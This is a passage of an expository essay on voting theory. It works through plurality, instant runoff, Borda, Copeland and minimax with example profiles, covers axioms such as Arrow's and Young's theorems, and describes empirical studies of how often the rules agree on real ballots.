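# How often voting rules agree in practice, and why theory stresses their differences

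## The main voting rules and two elections compared

A voting rule is a procedure that turns a group's ballots into a decision, most often the choice of a single winner. With two candidates, the choice of rule hardly matters, because one of them has more than half the votes unless they tie. With three or more, two sensible rules can elect different people from the same ballots. Jean-Charles de Borda and the Marquis de Condorcet argued about such cases in eighteenth-century France, and social choice theory, the field that grew out of their argument, has produced many more. Constructed examples show that rules can disagree, but finding out how often they do requires applying several rules to the ballots of real elections.

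Most of the rules in this literature use ranked ballots, on which each voter lists the candidates from best to worst. Theorists call the full set of ballots in an election a profile. A ballot written ACB ranks A first, C second and B last.

### How the rules count

Plurality counts only voters' first choices, and the candidate with the most wins, even with well under half. It is by far the most common voting rule in use, according to *Voting Methods*, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey of the field.

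Plurality with runoff adds a second stage. If nobody has more than half of the first places, the two leading candidates meet in a head-to-head vote. France elects its president this way. Instant runoff uses a single ranked ballot. It eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places, transfers those ballots to the next candidate on each, and repeats until someone holds a majority of the remaining ballots. It is also called Hare, the alternative vote and, in the United States, ranked-choice voting. San Francisco adopted it in 2004, and Alaska and Maine use it for statewide elections (McCune, Jones and colleagues, 2026, *Candidate Moderation under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting*). With three candidates, the two runoff rules are equivalent, since eliminating the candidate with the fewest first places leaves the top two.

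The Borda count gives candidates points according to their position on each ballot, and the candidate with the highest total wins. With three candidates, a first place earns 2 points, a second place 1 and a last place 0. With *n* candidates, the scale runs from *n* − 1 down to 0. Borda and plurality are both scoring rules, which assign a fixed number of points to each position. Plurality gives 1 point for a first place and 0 for any other position.

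Copeland and minimax compare candidates head-to-head using the original ballots, with no extra round of voting. To compare X with Y, one counts how many ballots rank X above Y and how many rank Y above X. Copeland's rule subtracts each candidate's head-to-head losses from their wins and elects the candidate with the highest score, regardless of the size of each win. Minimax takes size into account by finding, for each candidate, the largest number of voters who prefer any single rival. It elects the candidate for whom that number is smallest.

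Approval voting uses a different ballot, on which voters tick as many candidates as they like. The candidate with the most ticks wins. A ranking does not show where a voter would stop ticking, so the same set of rankings is compatible with many approval results.

Some voters cast truncated ballots, which rank only some of the candidates, so Borda needs a convention for scoring the rest. McCune and colleagues give unranked candidates zero points, while other conventions give them more. The choice can decide a close race. The scores in *Ranked Choice Bedlam in a 2022 Oakland School Director Election* (2023) show that the Borda winner of a 2022 school board election in Oakland, California, changes with the convention.

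### The Condorcet winner and the majority cycle

A Condorcet winner is a candidate whom a strict majority prefers to each other candidate in head-to-head comparison. An election has at most one, and Copeland and minimax always elect that candidate when there is one. Copeland does so because the Condorcet winner wins every comparison, a record no other candidate can match. Minimax does so because fewer than half the voters prefer any given rival to the Condorcet winner, while more than half prefer the Condorcet winner to any other candidate. Rules with this guarantee are called Condorcet-consistent. Plurality, the two runoff rules and Borda all lack it.

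Borda can fail to elect the Condorcet winner, even though a Borda score is a sum of head-to-head votes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with 21 voters and four candidates: 3 voters rank ABCD, 5 rank ACBD, 7 rank BDCA and 6 rank CBDA. C is the Condorcet winner, beating A by 13 to 8, B by 11 to 10 and D by 14 to 7. C's votes in these contests add up to a Borda score of 38. B loses to C by one vote but beats D by 21 to 0, and has a Borda score of 44. Condorcet's principle therefore picks C, Borda picks B, and plurality picks A, whom 13 of the 21 voters rank last. Scholars still disagree about whether B or C ought to win.

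Sometimes there is no Condorcet winner. Suppose three voters cast the ballots ABC, BCA and CAB. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. These preferences form a majority cycle, even though each voter's own ranking is consistent. Whichever candidate wins, two of the three voters would have preferred the same other candidate.

The three-voter cycle produces ties because it is so symmetrical. In less symmetrical cycles, the rules can elect different candidates. In another profile from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 7 voters rank ABCD, 5 rank BCDA, 4 rank DBCA and 3 rank CDAB. Majorities prefer A to B (10 to 9), B to C (16 to 3) and C to A (12 to 7). Plurality elects A with 7 first places. Plurality with runoff also elects A, who beats B in the runoff by 10 to 9. Instant runoff eliminates C, then B, and elects D over A by 12 to 7. Borda and minimax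 both elect B, and Copeland leaves B and C tied.

Cycles like this are uncommon in public elections. In *BallotRank* (2026), all but two of 538 American ranked-choice elections had a Condorcet winner. *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022* (2023) documents a 2021 city council race in Ward 2 of Minneapolis that had none.

### An election that splits the rules

Rules can disagree without any cycle at all. Take 100 voters and three candidates.

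| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 38 | A, C, B |
| 34 | B, C, A |
| 17 | C, B, A |
| 11 | C, A, B |

A has 38 first places, B has 34 and C has 17 + 11 = 28. Plurality therefore elects A.

Nobody has a majority, so instant runoff eliminates C, who has the fewest first-place votes. The 17 CBA ballots go to B and the 11 CAB ballots go to A, so B wins by 51 to 49. Plurality with runoff gives the same result.

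C wins both of its pairwise comparisons. Everyone except the 38 ACB voters prefers C to A, so C beats A by 62 to 38. Everyone except the 34 BCA voters prefers C to B, so C beats B by 66 to 34. C is therefore the Condorcet winner, and both Copeland and minimax elect C.

Borda also elects C. C gets 2 points from each of 28 ballots and 1 point from each of the other 72, for a total of 128. A has 2 × 38 + 11 = 87 points, and B has 2 × 34 + 17 = 85.

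So each of the three candidates wins under at least one well-known rule, because the rules use different parts of the same ballots. C has the fewest first-choice votes and therefore loses under plurality and both runoff rules. But no voter ranks C last, whereas 51 rank A last and 49 rank B last. Plurality counts only first choices, so these last-place rankings don't affect its result. Instant runoff counts a voter's lower choice only after eliminating the candidates ranked above it, and it eliminates C before it can count the second-place rankings C received from A's and B's supporters.

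C would win even if second places counted for much less than they do under Borda. Suppose a first place is worth 1 point and a second place *s* points, with *s* between 0 (plurality) and 1. Borda is equivalent to *s* = ½. The scores are then 38 + 11*s* for A, 34 + 17*s* for B and 28 + 72*s* for C. C overtakes A when *s* exceeds 10/61, or about a sixth of a point. B, the instant-runoff winner, does not win for any value of *s*.

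Approval voting could elect any of the three candidates. If every voter ticks only their first choice, A wins with 38 votes. If every voter ticks their top two, C wins with 100. If the 17 CBA voters tick their top two and everyone else ticks only their first choice, B wins with 51.

Something close to this artificial profile occurred in the 2009 mayoral election in Burlington, Vermont. Instant runoff elected Bob Kiss although Andy Montroll was the Condorcet winner, as *The Curious Case of the 2021 Minneapolis Ward 2 City Council Election* (2021) explains. Plurality, instant runoff and Borda each gave a different winner on those ballots, according to *Ranked Choice Bedlam in a 2022 Oakland School Director Election*. Burlington's voters later repealed instant runoff.

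### The same election with nine ballots changed

Suppose six of the ACB voters come to like C slightly better than A, and three of the BCA voters come to like C slightly better than B. Each of these nine voters swaps only the top two names on the ballot.

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 32 | A, C, B |
| 31 | B, C, A |
| 20 | C, B, A |
| 17 | C, A, B |

C now has 37 first places, A has 32 and B has 31, so plurality elects C. Instant runoff eliminates B, whose 31 ballots all list C next, and C beats A by 68 to 32. The runoff between the top two is the same contest. C also beats B head to head, by 69 to 31, so Copeland and minimax elect C. Borda does too, with 137 points for C, 82 for B and 81 for A.

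| Rule | Winner with the original ballots | Winner after nine ballots change |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | A | C |
| Plurality with runoff | B | C |
| Instant runoff | B | C |
| Borda | C | C |
| Copeland | C | C |
| Minimax | C | C |

Every ranked rule in the table now elects C. So does any scoring rule that gives between 0 and 1 point for second place, because C has the most first places and by far the most second places. Only approval voting could still elect someone else. If the 20 CBA voters tick two names and everyone else ticks one, B wins with 51 approvals.

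The voters are nearly as divided as before. No candidate is the first choice of a majority. A is still the last choice of 51 voters and B of 49, and B still beats A by 51 to 49. Majorities also rank the candidates in the same order (C, then B, then A) in both profiles. The difference is that C is now the first choice of 37 voters, up from 28.

*Can ranked-choice voting elect the least popular candidate?* (2026) points out that when an election has three candidates and a Condorcet winner, instant runoff fails to elect that candidate if and only if he or she has the fewest first places. A Condorcet winner who survives the first count faces one opponent in the final, and a Condorcet winner beats any single opponent. In the original profile, C had the fewest first places and was eliminated. Moving nine ballots was more than enough to prevent that. Moving four would have been enough if all four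 had come from B's supporters. B would then have had 30 first places to C's 32, and C would have gone on to beat A by 62 to 38. Plurality would still have elected A.

### Can differ, seldom differ

Anyone can choose numbers that make the rules conflict, as in the original profile, or agree, as in the other one, so these examples don't show how often real electorates resemble each profile.

The first claim, that voting rules can differ badly, comes from theorists, who have mostly been interested in what is possible. They have shown that no choice of numbers will make the rules agree in every case, because the rules obey different and partly incompatible principles. Regenwetter, Grofman and colleagues recount in *Behavioural social choice* that the mathematician Donald Saari went further and showed how to construct profiles with virtually any combination of conflicting results.

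The other claim, that voting rules rarely disagree in practice, comes from studies that counted real ballots under several rules. *The Unexpected Empirical Consensus Among Consensus Methods*, a study of four American Psychological Association elections, reported an unexpected degree of agreement among Condorcet's majority comparisons, Borda and plurality. Regenwetter and colleagues studied more of the association's elections and concluded that the theoretical literature may be too pessimistic about how often the rules agree.

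A proof that voting rules can conflict is consistent with a finding that they rarely do, but that finding depends on which elections are counted. In *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections*, Boehmer and Schaar (2023) compared rules on rankings drawn from sports results, music charts, indicators of city life and other sources. They too found that the rules often chose the same winner, but they doubted that the agreement was general. It seemed to them to hold only when there is a Condorcet winner, when voters greatly outnumber candidates, or both.

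## What the axioms prove about disagreement

The proofs that voting rules conflict start from axioms, which are requirements that a rule must meet on every possible profile. One axiom, for instance, is that a rule never elects X when all the voters prefer Y to X. A single counterexample is enough for a rule to fail an axiom, even if no real electorate has ever produced it. The rule fails whether it violates the axiom on one profile in a billion or on half of them.

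Two voting rules that choose the same winner on every profile satisfy the same axioms about winners. So if one rule satisfies such an axiom and another fails it, they must choose different winners on at least one profile. This argument doesn't show whether they differ on any others.

### Five axioms and six rules

The Condorcet criterion is another name for Condorcet consistency.

Monotonicity requires that a winner who moves up on some ballots, with nothing else changed, still wins. Both runoff rules can violate it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 6 voters rank ABC, 5 rank CAB, 4 rank BCA and 2 rank BAC. C has the fewest first places and is eliminated, and A beats B by 11 to 6. If the two BAC voters move A to the top, B drops to 4 first places and is eliminated instead of C, and A then loses to C by 9 to 8.

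The participation axiom requires that no voter get a worse result by voting sincerely than by staying home. Theorists call a violation the no-show paradox. Suppose 4 voters rank ABC, 3 rank BCA, 1 ranks CAB and 3 rank CBA. The runoff rules eliminate B, and C beats A by 7 to 4, which is the worst result for the four ABC voters. If two of those four had stayed home, A would have been eliminated instead and B would have beaten C by 5 to 4.

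Reinforcement requires that if two separate groups of voters both choose X from the same candidates, the merged group chooses X too. Where there are ties, the winners in the merged group must be exactly the candidates who won in both. Scoring rules satisfy this because the points from the two groups add up. The runoff rules do not, and *Review of Paradoxes Afflicting Various Voting Procedures* (Felsenthal, 2010) shows this with two districts. In the first, which has 17 voters, B beats C in the final by 10 to 7. In the second, B wins with 8 first places out of 15. When the districts merge, C is eliminated first instead of A, and A beats B by 17 to 15.

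Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) requires that the collective ranking of two candidates depend only on how each voter ranks those two. For rules that only pick a winner, the usual version is that removing a losing candidate from the ballots must not make the winner lose. All the main ranked rules fail it because they become a majority vote when only two candidates remain. Suppose three voters rank the candidates ABC, BCA and CAB, and such a rule elects A. If B is removed, two of the three voters prefer C to A, so C wins. The same problem arises if the rule elects B or C, so any rule that becomes a majority vote between two candidates fails.

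Felsenthal checked 17 voting rules against a longer list of such requirements. The results for the six ranked rules compared here are as follows.

| Rule | Condorcet criterion | Monotonicity | Participation | Reinforcement | IIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Plurality with runoff | No | No | No | No | No |
| Instant runoff | No | No | No | No | No |
| Borda | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
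| Copeland | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Minimax | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |

The table does not reliably show which rules elect the same candidates. Plurality and Borda have identical rows, yet they elected different candidates in the first 100-voter profile above. Monotonicity, participation and reinforcement also compare one rule's results on different sets of ballots, while winner agreement compares two rules on the same ballots. So a rule may violate participation in an election where every other rule would have elected the same person.

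### Condorcet's 81 voters

The Condorcet criterion bears more directly on disagreement because it specifies which candidate should win. In 1785, Condorcet published a profile on which no sensible scoring rule elects that candidate.

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 30 | A, B, C |
| 1 | A, C, B |
| 29 | B, A, C |
| 10 | B, C, A |
| 10 | C, A, B |
| 1 | C, B, A |

A beats B by 41 to 40 and C by 60 to 21, so A is the Condorcet winner. Borda gives B 109 points, A 101 and C 33.

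Different weights do not rescue A. A has 31 first places and 39 second places, B has 39 first places and 31 second places, and each has 11 last places. With 1 point for a first place and *s* for a second, as before:

- A scores 31 + 39*s*.
- B scores 39 + 31*s*.
- B leads A by 8 − 8*s*, or 8(1 − *s*).

B leads A for every *s* below 1, and the two tie on 70 points at *s* = 1. A can win outright only if a second place earns more than a first.

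On these ballots, instant runoff eliminates C, transfers ten of C's eleven ballots to A, and elects A by 41 to 40. In the 100-voter profile, Borda elected the Condorcet winner and instant runoff did not, so neither rule is always closer to Condorcet's principle.

*Voting Procedures* (Brams and Fishburn, 2002) shows that this can happen with only seven voters: 3 rank XAB, 2 rank ABX, 1 ranks AXB and 1 ranks BXA. X beats both A and B by 4 to 3. But X and A have three first places each, and A has three second places to X's two, so A outscores X whenever a second place is worth more than a last place. Fishburn proved a general form in 1974. For any number of candidates *m* of three or more, there is a profile with a Condorcet winner in which every scoring rule puts at least *m* − 2 candidates ahead of that winner.

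Saari disputes that A ought to win, in an argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out. Of the 81 voters, 30 form a perfect cycle, with ten each for ABC, BCA and CAB. Three more form the opposite cycle, with one each for ACB, CBA and BAC. Each candidate comes first, second and last equally often in a perfect cycle, so Saari holds that these 33 voters cancel out. That leaves 20 voters for ABC and 28 for BAC, so B wins.

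The grouping also shows where the two principles conflict. The thirty voters in the first cycle prefer A to B by 20 to 10, a lead of 10. The opposite cycle reduces that lead by 1 and the remaining 48 voters reduce it by 8, which leaves A ahead by one vote. A is therefore the Condorcet winner only because of voters whose ballots cancel out under a scoring rule. Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki have since proved that no Condorcet-consistent rule cancels such groups on every profile.

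The Borda count can fail to elect a Condorcet winner, but it never ranks one last. A candidate's Borda score is the sum of their votes in head-to-head comparisons. A Condorcet winner takes more than half the votes in every comparison, so their score is always above average. Brams and Fishburn credit this result to John Smith's work of 1973, along with its converse, that every other scoring rule ranks the Condorcet winner last in some profile.

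### Properties that no rule can combine

Borda satisfies reinforcement but not the Condorcet criterion. Young and Levenglick proved in 1978 that no voting rule satisfies both. An example with nine voters and three candidates is enough to show this.

In a first group of six voters, 2 rank ABC, 2 rank BCA and 2 rank CAB. The rule must choose at least one winner from this cycle. Suppose B is among the winners. In a second group, 1 voter ranks ABC and 2 rank BAC. B is the Condorcet winner there, so the rule elects B alone, and reinforcement then requires it to elect B alone when the two groups are merged. But among all nine voters, A beats both B and C by 5 to 4, so A is the Condorcet winner and the rule must elect A. B therefore cannot be among the winners in the first group. Replacing A with B, B with C and C with A in both groups leaves the first group unchanged, so the same argument rules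 out C. Repeating the replacement rules out A, which leaves no possible winner.

Young had already worked out, in 1975, which rules reinforcement permits. The theorem assumes that voters submit complete rankings without ties and that the rule works for electorates of any size. It uses four axioms:

- Anonymity: exchanging ballots between voters does not affect the result.
- Neutrality: exchanging two candidates' names on every ballot exchanges them in the result.
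- Reinforcement, as above.
- Continuity: if one group elects X alone, then enough copies of that group, merged with any other group, also elect X alone.

A voting rule satisfies anonymity, neutrality, reinforcement and continuity if and only if it is a scoring rule. In Brams and Fishburn's statement of this result, adding monotonicity ensures that a lower position never earns more points than a higher one, and a further condition excludes the rule that always declares a tie. No scoring rule satisfies the Condorcet criterion, so anyone who accepts anonymity, neutrality and continuity must choose between that criterion and reinforcement.

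Hervé Moulin found a similar conflict with participation in 1988. With at least four candidates, every Condorcet-consistent rule that always picks a single winner is open to the no-show paradox. Moulin's proof needed 25 voters. Brandt, Geist and Peters (2017) reduced that to 12 in *Optimal bounds for the no-show paradox via SAT solving*, using SAT solvers, programs that test whether a set of logical conditions can all hold together.

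Arrow's theorem, the best known of these results, applies to rules that turn a profile into a ranking of all the candidates. For three or more candidates, it shows that no such rule meets all of the following conditions:

- Universal domain: the rule gives a result for every profile.
- Unanimity: if every voter ranks X above Y, so does the result.
- IIA: the order of X and Y in the result depends only on each voter's order of X and Y.
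- Non-dictatorship: there is no voter whose strict preferences the result follows on every profile.

Arrow's theorem depends heavily on universal domain, the requirement that a rule handle every possible profile. If the only profiles that came up had no majority cycles or tied comparisons, a rule could rank every pair of candidates by majority vote. It would produce a consistent ranking, respect unanimity, satisfy IIA and treat all voters alike. The theorem rules this out in general because some possible profiles have cycles, and it would do so even if no electorate ever produced a cycle.

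### How many results one profile can give

Disagreement is as easy to construct within a single family of rules as between conflicting principles. In *Millions of Election Outcomes from a Single Profile*, Saari (1991) studied how the ranking of the candidates changes when the ballots stay fixed and only the scoring weights vary. Mathur and Bhattacharyya (2017) report in *On the Gap between Outcomes of Voting Rules* that Saari showed a profile with ten candidates can yield over 84 million different rankings.

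The figure of 84 million must include rankings with ties, because ten candidates have only 10! = 3,628,800 strict rankings. With ties counted, they have 102,247,563 possible rankings. For strict rankings alone, Saari (2008), in *Mathematics and Voting*, gives the exact maximum from one profile with *n* candidates as (*n* − 1) × (*n* − 1)!. For ten candidates this is 9 × 362,880 = 3,265,920, or nine-tenths of all strict rankings.

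Saari's own three-candidate example shows how the counting works. Three voters rank ABC, 2 rank ACB, 2 rank BCA and 4 rank CBA. With 1 point for a first place and *s* for a second, A scores 5, B scores 2 + 7*s* and C scores 4 + 4*s*. The ranking changes as *s* rises:

| Points for second place | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Below 1/4 | A, C, B |
| Exactly 1/4 | A and C tie, then B |
| Between 1/4 and 3/7 | C, A, B |
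| Exactly 3/7 | C, then A and B tie |
| Between 3/7 and 2/3 | C, B, A |
| Exactly 2/3 | B and C tie, then A |
| Above 2/3 | B, C, A |

That makes seven rankings, four of them strict, the maximum the formula allows for three candidates. Each candidate wins for some value of *s*, even though C is the Condorcet winner, beating both rivals 6 to 5. Saari proved that with four or more candidates, there is a profile in which every candidate can finish in every position, depending on the weights.

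The millions of rankings come from millions of sets of weights, few of which anyone has proposed using. With ten candidates, a scoring rule has eight weights left to choose after first place is set at 1 and last place at 0. Plurality and Borda are only two of the possible rules, but another of Saari's theorems, which Brams and Fishburn report, shows that they can also disagree completely. For any two rankings of the candidates, even exact opposites, some profile produces one under plurality and the other under Borda.

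Mathur and Bhattacharyya studied how much such a disagreement could matter to voters by comparing two rules' winners head to head, on a scale that reaches 1 when every voter prefers one winner to the other. For *m* candidates, the gap between common rules such as plurality, Borda, Copeland and minimax can come close to 1 − 2/*m*. With ten candidates that is 0.8, so in the worst cases a large majority of voters prefers one rule's winner to the other's.

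### A bad profile exists, but how often?

Like the 100-voter example, all these results show that a bad profile exists, but they don't show how often one occurs. *Minimal voting paradoxes* observes that many voting paradoxes appear only in rather contrived circumstances and need a certain number of voters and candidates. An example with few voters isn't necessarily common either. Moulin's clash needs only 12 voters, but they have to hold particular combinations of rankings.

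Estimating how often voting rules disagree, rather than proving that they can, requires either real ballots or an assumption about how ballots arise. Saari and Tataru used an assumption. For large three-candidate elections, they calculated a probability of 0.69 that changing the scoring weights changes the ranking. They assumed that all six rankings are equally popular on average, which amounts to assuming a close race among all three candidates. They also counted any change in the ranking, including those that leave the winner in place.

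Defenders of the axiomatic approach can reply that frequency is the wrong test for some failures. Felsenthal argues that four faults should disqualify a rule, however improbable they are: electing a candidate when all the voters prefer the same other candidate, electing a candidate whom a majority ranks last, passing over a candidate whom a majority ranks first, and violating monotonicity. Plurality can elect a majority's last choice. If 3 voters rank ABC, 2 rank BCA and 2 rank CBA, it elects A, whom four of the seven rank last. Borda can pass over a majority's first choice. With 51 voters for ABC and 49 for BCA, it elects B by 149 points to 102, although 51 voters rank A first. The runoff rules violate monotonicity.

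Only three of Felsenthal's 17 rules have none of these faults. They are Copeland's, Duncan Black's and John Kemeny's, all of which are Condorcet-consistent. Felsenthal does consider likelihood when judging the remaining faults, and regards a fault that appears only when there is a majority cycle as more tolerable than one that can appear when there is a Condorcet winner.

The reply is persuasive where the stakes are high. An office-holder elected through a rare failure governs for a full term, and a city such as Burlington holds so few mayoral elections that a low failure rate is little comfort to those who lose by one. Felsenthal's claim of a wide consensus that the listed faults disqualify a rule is harder to accept, because Britain elects its House of Commons by plurality and Australia elects its House of Representatives by instant runoff. The argument is about how much a failure would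 matter and doesn't establish how many failures there are.

### Axioms as measured quantities

Some researchers now count axiom violations in actual ballots. McCune and Graham-Squire, for example, searched Scottish local elections for failures of monotonicity. *Quantitative Relaxations of Arrow's Axioms* (Sana, Wells and colleagues, 2025) measures how badly a rule breaks an axiom on a given profile. It replaces the pass-or-fail versions of IIA and unanimity with scores from 0 to 1.

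The IIA score measures how much a rule's ranking changes when a candidate drops out. For each candidate, one compares the original ranking with that candidate removed to the ranking the rule produces when the candidate is removed from the ballots. The difference is the number of swaps of neighbouring candidates needed to turn one ranking into the other. With *m* candidates, these differences can total at most *m*(*m* − 1)(*m* − 2)/2. The score is 1 minus the ratio of the actual total to this maximum. A score of 0.8 means that removing a candidate causes, on average, a fifth of the swaps needed to completely reverse the ranking of the others.

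The unanimity score is based on the pair of candidates on which the fewest voters agree with the rule's ranking. *M* is the share of voters who agree on that pair, with voters who ranked neither candidate counting as half in agreement. The score is 1 if *M* is at least one half and *M*/(1 − *M*) otherwise, so it falls to 0 when the rule contradicts a unanimous electorate. The ordinary unanimity axiom does not apply to most real elections, because voters are almost never unanimous, but this score also falls when a rule overrides a large majority.

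Arrow's theorem also holds for these scores. A rule has an IIA score of 1 and a unanimity score above 0 on every profile if and only if it is a dictatorship. Every other rule falls short on at least one profile, and the scores measure by how much on any given profile.

Sana and colleagues applied the scores to 1,070 Scottish local elections. Each Scottish ward elects several councillors by the single transferable vote (STV), a multi-winner version of instant runoff, so the researchers converted the results into rankings based on the order in which candidates were elected and eliminated. They compared STV with plurality, Borda, and two rules that give one point to each of a voter's top two or top three candidates. Their worked example is the 2022 election in Renfrewshire's Ward 2, which had five candidates.

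| Rule | IIA score | Unanimity score |
|---|---|---|
| Borda | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Top two | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Top three | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Plurality | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| STV | 0.73 | 0.44 |

With five candidates the maximum is 30 swaps, so Borda's 0.93 corresponds to 2 swaps, plurality's 0.80 to 6 and STV's 0.73 to 8. A unanimity score of 0.44 means that plurality and STV put some pair of candidates in an order that only about 31 per cent of voters supported.

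Yet all five rules ranked Cathy McEwan of the Scottish National Party, the Condorcet winner, first. Plurality and STV lost points on unanimity only because of how they ordered the other four candidates. They put Edward Grady above Jim Paterson and Dale Nelson above Kate Hughes, though the majority preferred the opposite order in both pairs.

Across all the Scottish elections, Sana and colleagues found that Borda most often had the highest score on both measures. Elections with more candidates tended to have better IIA scores but more conflicts with majority preferences. The ballots come from contests for three or four seats, and many voters ranked only as many candidates as there were seats. The scoring rules gave no points to candidates left off a ballot. The researchers decline to call their scores measures of fairness. A rule can give stable results when candidates withdraw and agree with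 majority preferences, but still leave a large minority without a seat.

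## How agreement between rules is measured

To measure how often voting rules agree, a researcher obtains the ballots, decides how to handle faulty or incomplete ones, applies each rule, breaks any ties and compares the results. Each step involves choices, and some of these can change the winner of a close election.

### From ballots to a profile

Many American election offices release a cast vote record, an anonymous list of the rankings on every ballot. Researchers turn it into a profile by counting identical rankings, but first they have to decide how to interpret voters' mistakes. Some voters skip a rank, and others give two candidates the same rank, which officials call an overvote. *Ranked Choice Bedlam in a 2022 Oakland School Director Election* describes how jurisdictions treat these mistakes differently. Alameda County, which includes Oakland, moves later choices up to fill skipped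 ranks, and ignores an overvote and everything ranked below it. Minneapolis ignores only the overvote and continues to the next rank. Alaska stops reading a ballot after two blank ranks in a row.

These rules rarely matter, but they could have decided a 2021 council race in Portland, Maine. Brandon Mazer and Roberto Rodriguez tied at 8,529 votes each in the software's final round, and a hand recount put Rodriguez narrowly ahead. Under the Minneapolis rules, the software would have shown Mazer winning 8,552 to 8,539.

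Many valid ballots leave some candidates unranked. One solution, used by Boehmer and Schaar, is to delete voters and candidates until every remaining voter has ranked every remaining candidate. All the remaining comparisons then come from actual ballots, but the elections shrink. Those built from daily Spotify charts averaged about 248 songs before the deletions, and the ones still large enough to use averaged about 21 afterward.

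Another solution is to fill in the missing ranks. *Can ranked-choice voting elect the least popular candidate?* does this in proportion to the complete ballots. If 30 voters rank ABC and 20 rank ACB, 100 ballots that name only A become 60 ABC and 40 ACB. This keeps every ballot, but it assumes that voters who named only A would split between B and C in the same proportions as those who ranked all three.

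The third option is to leave the ballots truncated and adapt the rules. In a head-to-head comparison, a ballot counts for a ranked candidate against an unranked one, and for neither if it ranks neither. A candidate can therefore win a comparison with less than half of all ballots. Instant runoff sets a ballot aside once all the candidates ranked on it are eliminated. The choice of scoring convention for Borda affects the results most.

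### Breaking ties

Boehmer and Schaar's test elections had only 30 voters and 15 candidates each, so ties were fairly common. Borda produced tied winners in about 1 per cent of elections and the other rules in about 5 per cent. Copeland produced ties in 37 per cent of the elections without a Condorcet winner.

The main results use a fixed order of the candidates to break ties, which favours agreement. If two rules both leave X and Y tied, a fixed order gives them the same winner every time, while separate coin tosses would give them different winners half the time.

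They also tried two measures that don't break ties. One counts two rules as agreeing if they share at least one winner. The other divides the number of shared winners by the number of candidates who win under either rule. In the 19-voter cycle described earlier, Borda elects B and Copeland leaves B and C tied, so the rules agree on the first measure and score ½ on the second. If ties are broken alphabetically, the rules agree, but they would disagree if the order put C before B.

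The way ties were handled made a large difference to how often plurality and instant runoff agreed. In elections without a Condorcet winner, they agreed half the time when ties were broken by a fixed order, and 71 per cent of the time when any shared winner counted as agreement. Ties are much less common in public elections with thousands of voters.

### Three measures

Winner agreement compares two rules with each other:

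winner agreement = elections in which both rules elect the same candidate ÷ all elections

Condorcet efficiency compares one rule with a standard, and leaves out elections that have no Condorcet winner:

Condorcet efficiency = elections in which the rule elects the Condorcet winner ÷ elections that have one

Four profiles from the earlier sections are enough to show the difference.

| Profile | Condorcet winner | Plurality | Instant runoff | Borda |
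|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 voters, original ballots | C | A | B | C |
| 100 voters, nine ballots changed | C | C | C | C |
| Condorcet's 81 voters | A | B | A | B |
| 19 voters in a cycle | None | A | D | B |

Three of the four profiles have a Condorcet winner. Instant runoff and Borda each elect the Condorcet winner in two of them, so both have a Condorcet efficiency of 2/3, while plurality's is 1/3. But instant runoff and Borda elect the same candidate in only one of the four profiles, so their winner agreement is 1/4. Borda agrees with plurality in two of the four, even though plurality has the lower efficiency.

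Spearman's rank correlation compares the full rankings that two rules produce. For each candidate, let *d* be the difference between their positions in the two rankings. With *n* candidates and no ties, the correlation is:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) ÷ (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for exact opposites. In the original 100-voter profile, plurality ranks the candidates A, B, C and Borda ranks them C, A, B. A and B each move one place and C moves two, so the squares of these changes add up to 6 and ρ = 1 − 36/24 = −0.5. For instant runoff, researchers use the order of elimination as the ranking.

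A high correlation between two rankings doesn't guarantee the same winner. With five candidates, two rankings that differ only in the order of the top two have different winners but a correlation of 0.9. Two rankings that share a winner but put the other four candidates in opposite orders have a correlation of 0.

### Equal efficiency, different winners

Two rules with the same Condorcet efficiency can fail to elect the Condorcet winner in different elections. In Boehmer and Schaar's data, plurality and Borda both had 88 per cent efficiency, but they chose the same winner in only 74 per cent of elections.

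About 86 per cent of those elections had a Condorcet winner, and each rule failed to elect that candidate in 12 per cent of them. If the two rules never failed in the same election, both would elect the Condorcet winner in 100 − 12 − 12 = 76 per cent of these elections, or about 65 per cent of the whole collection. If they always failed in the same elections and chose the same candidate each time, they would agree in every election that had a Condorcet winner. Two rules with equal efficiencies of 88 per cent can therefore agree on the winner in anywhere from about 65 to 100 per cent of all elections, depending also on how often they agree when there is no Condorcet winner.

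Plurality and Borda are likely to miss the Condorcet winner in different elections, because plurality ignores everything below first place and Borda counts it. Condorcet efficiencies guarantee a high rate of agreement only when they are very high. If two rules each elect the Condorcet winner in 99 per cent of the elections that have one, they must agree in at least 98 per cent of those elections.

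### Redrawing the ballots

Two rules may agree in an election only because a few voters happened to turn out. Bootstrapping tests for this by treating the ballots as a sample from a wider electorate. A computer builds a new profile by drawing ballots at random from the real one, putting each back before the next draw, so some ballots appear several times and others not at all. The researcher applies the rules to the new profile and repeats the process, often 1,000 times or more. If two rules agree in the real count and in nearly every redraw, their agreement reflects the wider electorate rather than chance turnout. Agreement in only 60 per cent of redraws means that the rules agreed in the real election because of a close count.

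*Instant Runoff Voting and the Reinforcement Paradox* (2025) applies this method to 416 real elections, each reduced to three candidates and redrawn 1,000 times. The researchers checked whether the ballots could be split into two groups in a way that violates reinforcement. This was possible in 103 of the real elections, and in about half of those the paradox reappeared in more than 90 per cent of redraws. In a 2023 council race in Ward 7 of Minneapolis, it reappeared in only 337 of the 1,000 redraws. Most redraws contained 1,001 ballots, even when the real election had many more. Small samples vary more than large ones, so this limit makes results in big elections look less secure than they are.

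An earlier study that the paper cites resampled American instant-runoff elections 10,000 times each to find cases where removing losing candidates would change the winner. Only five elections produced any. This spoiler effect can occur whenever instant runoff fails to elect a Condorcet winner, so the result suggests that its agreement with Condorcet-consistent rules seldom depended on a few ballots.

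### Scoring the candidates a voter leaves out

Redrawing the ballots cannot show how much a result depends on how truncated ballots are treated, because every redraw follows the same convention. If a voter ranks *k* of *n* candidates, the three usual Borda conventions all give the ranked candidates their normal points but differ in the points they give the rest.

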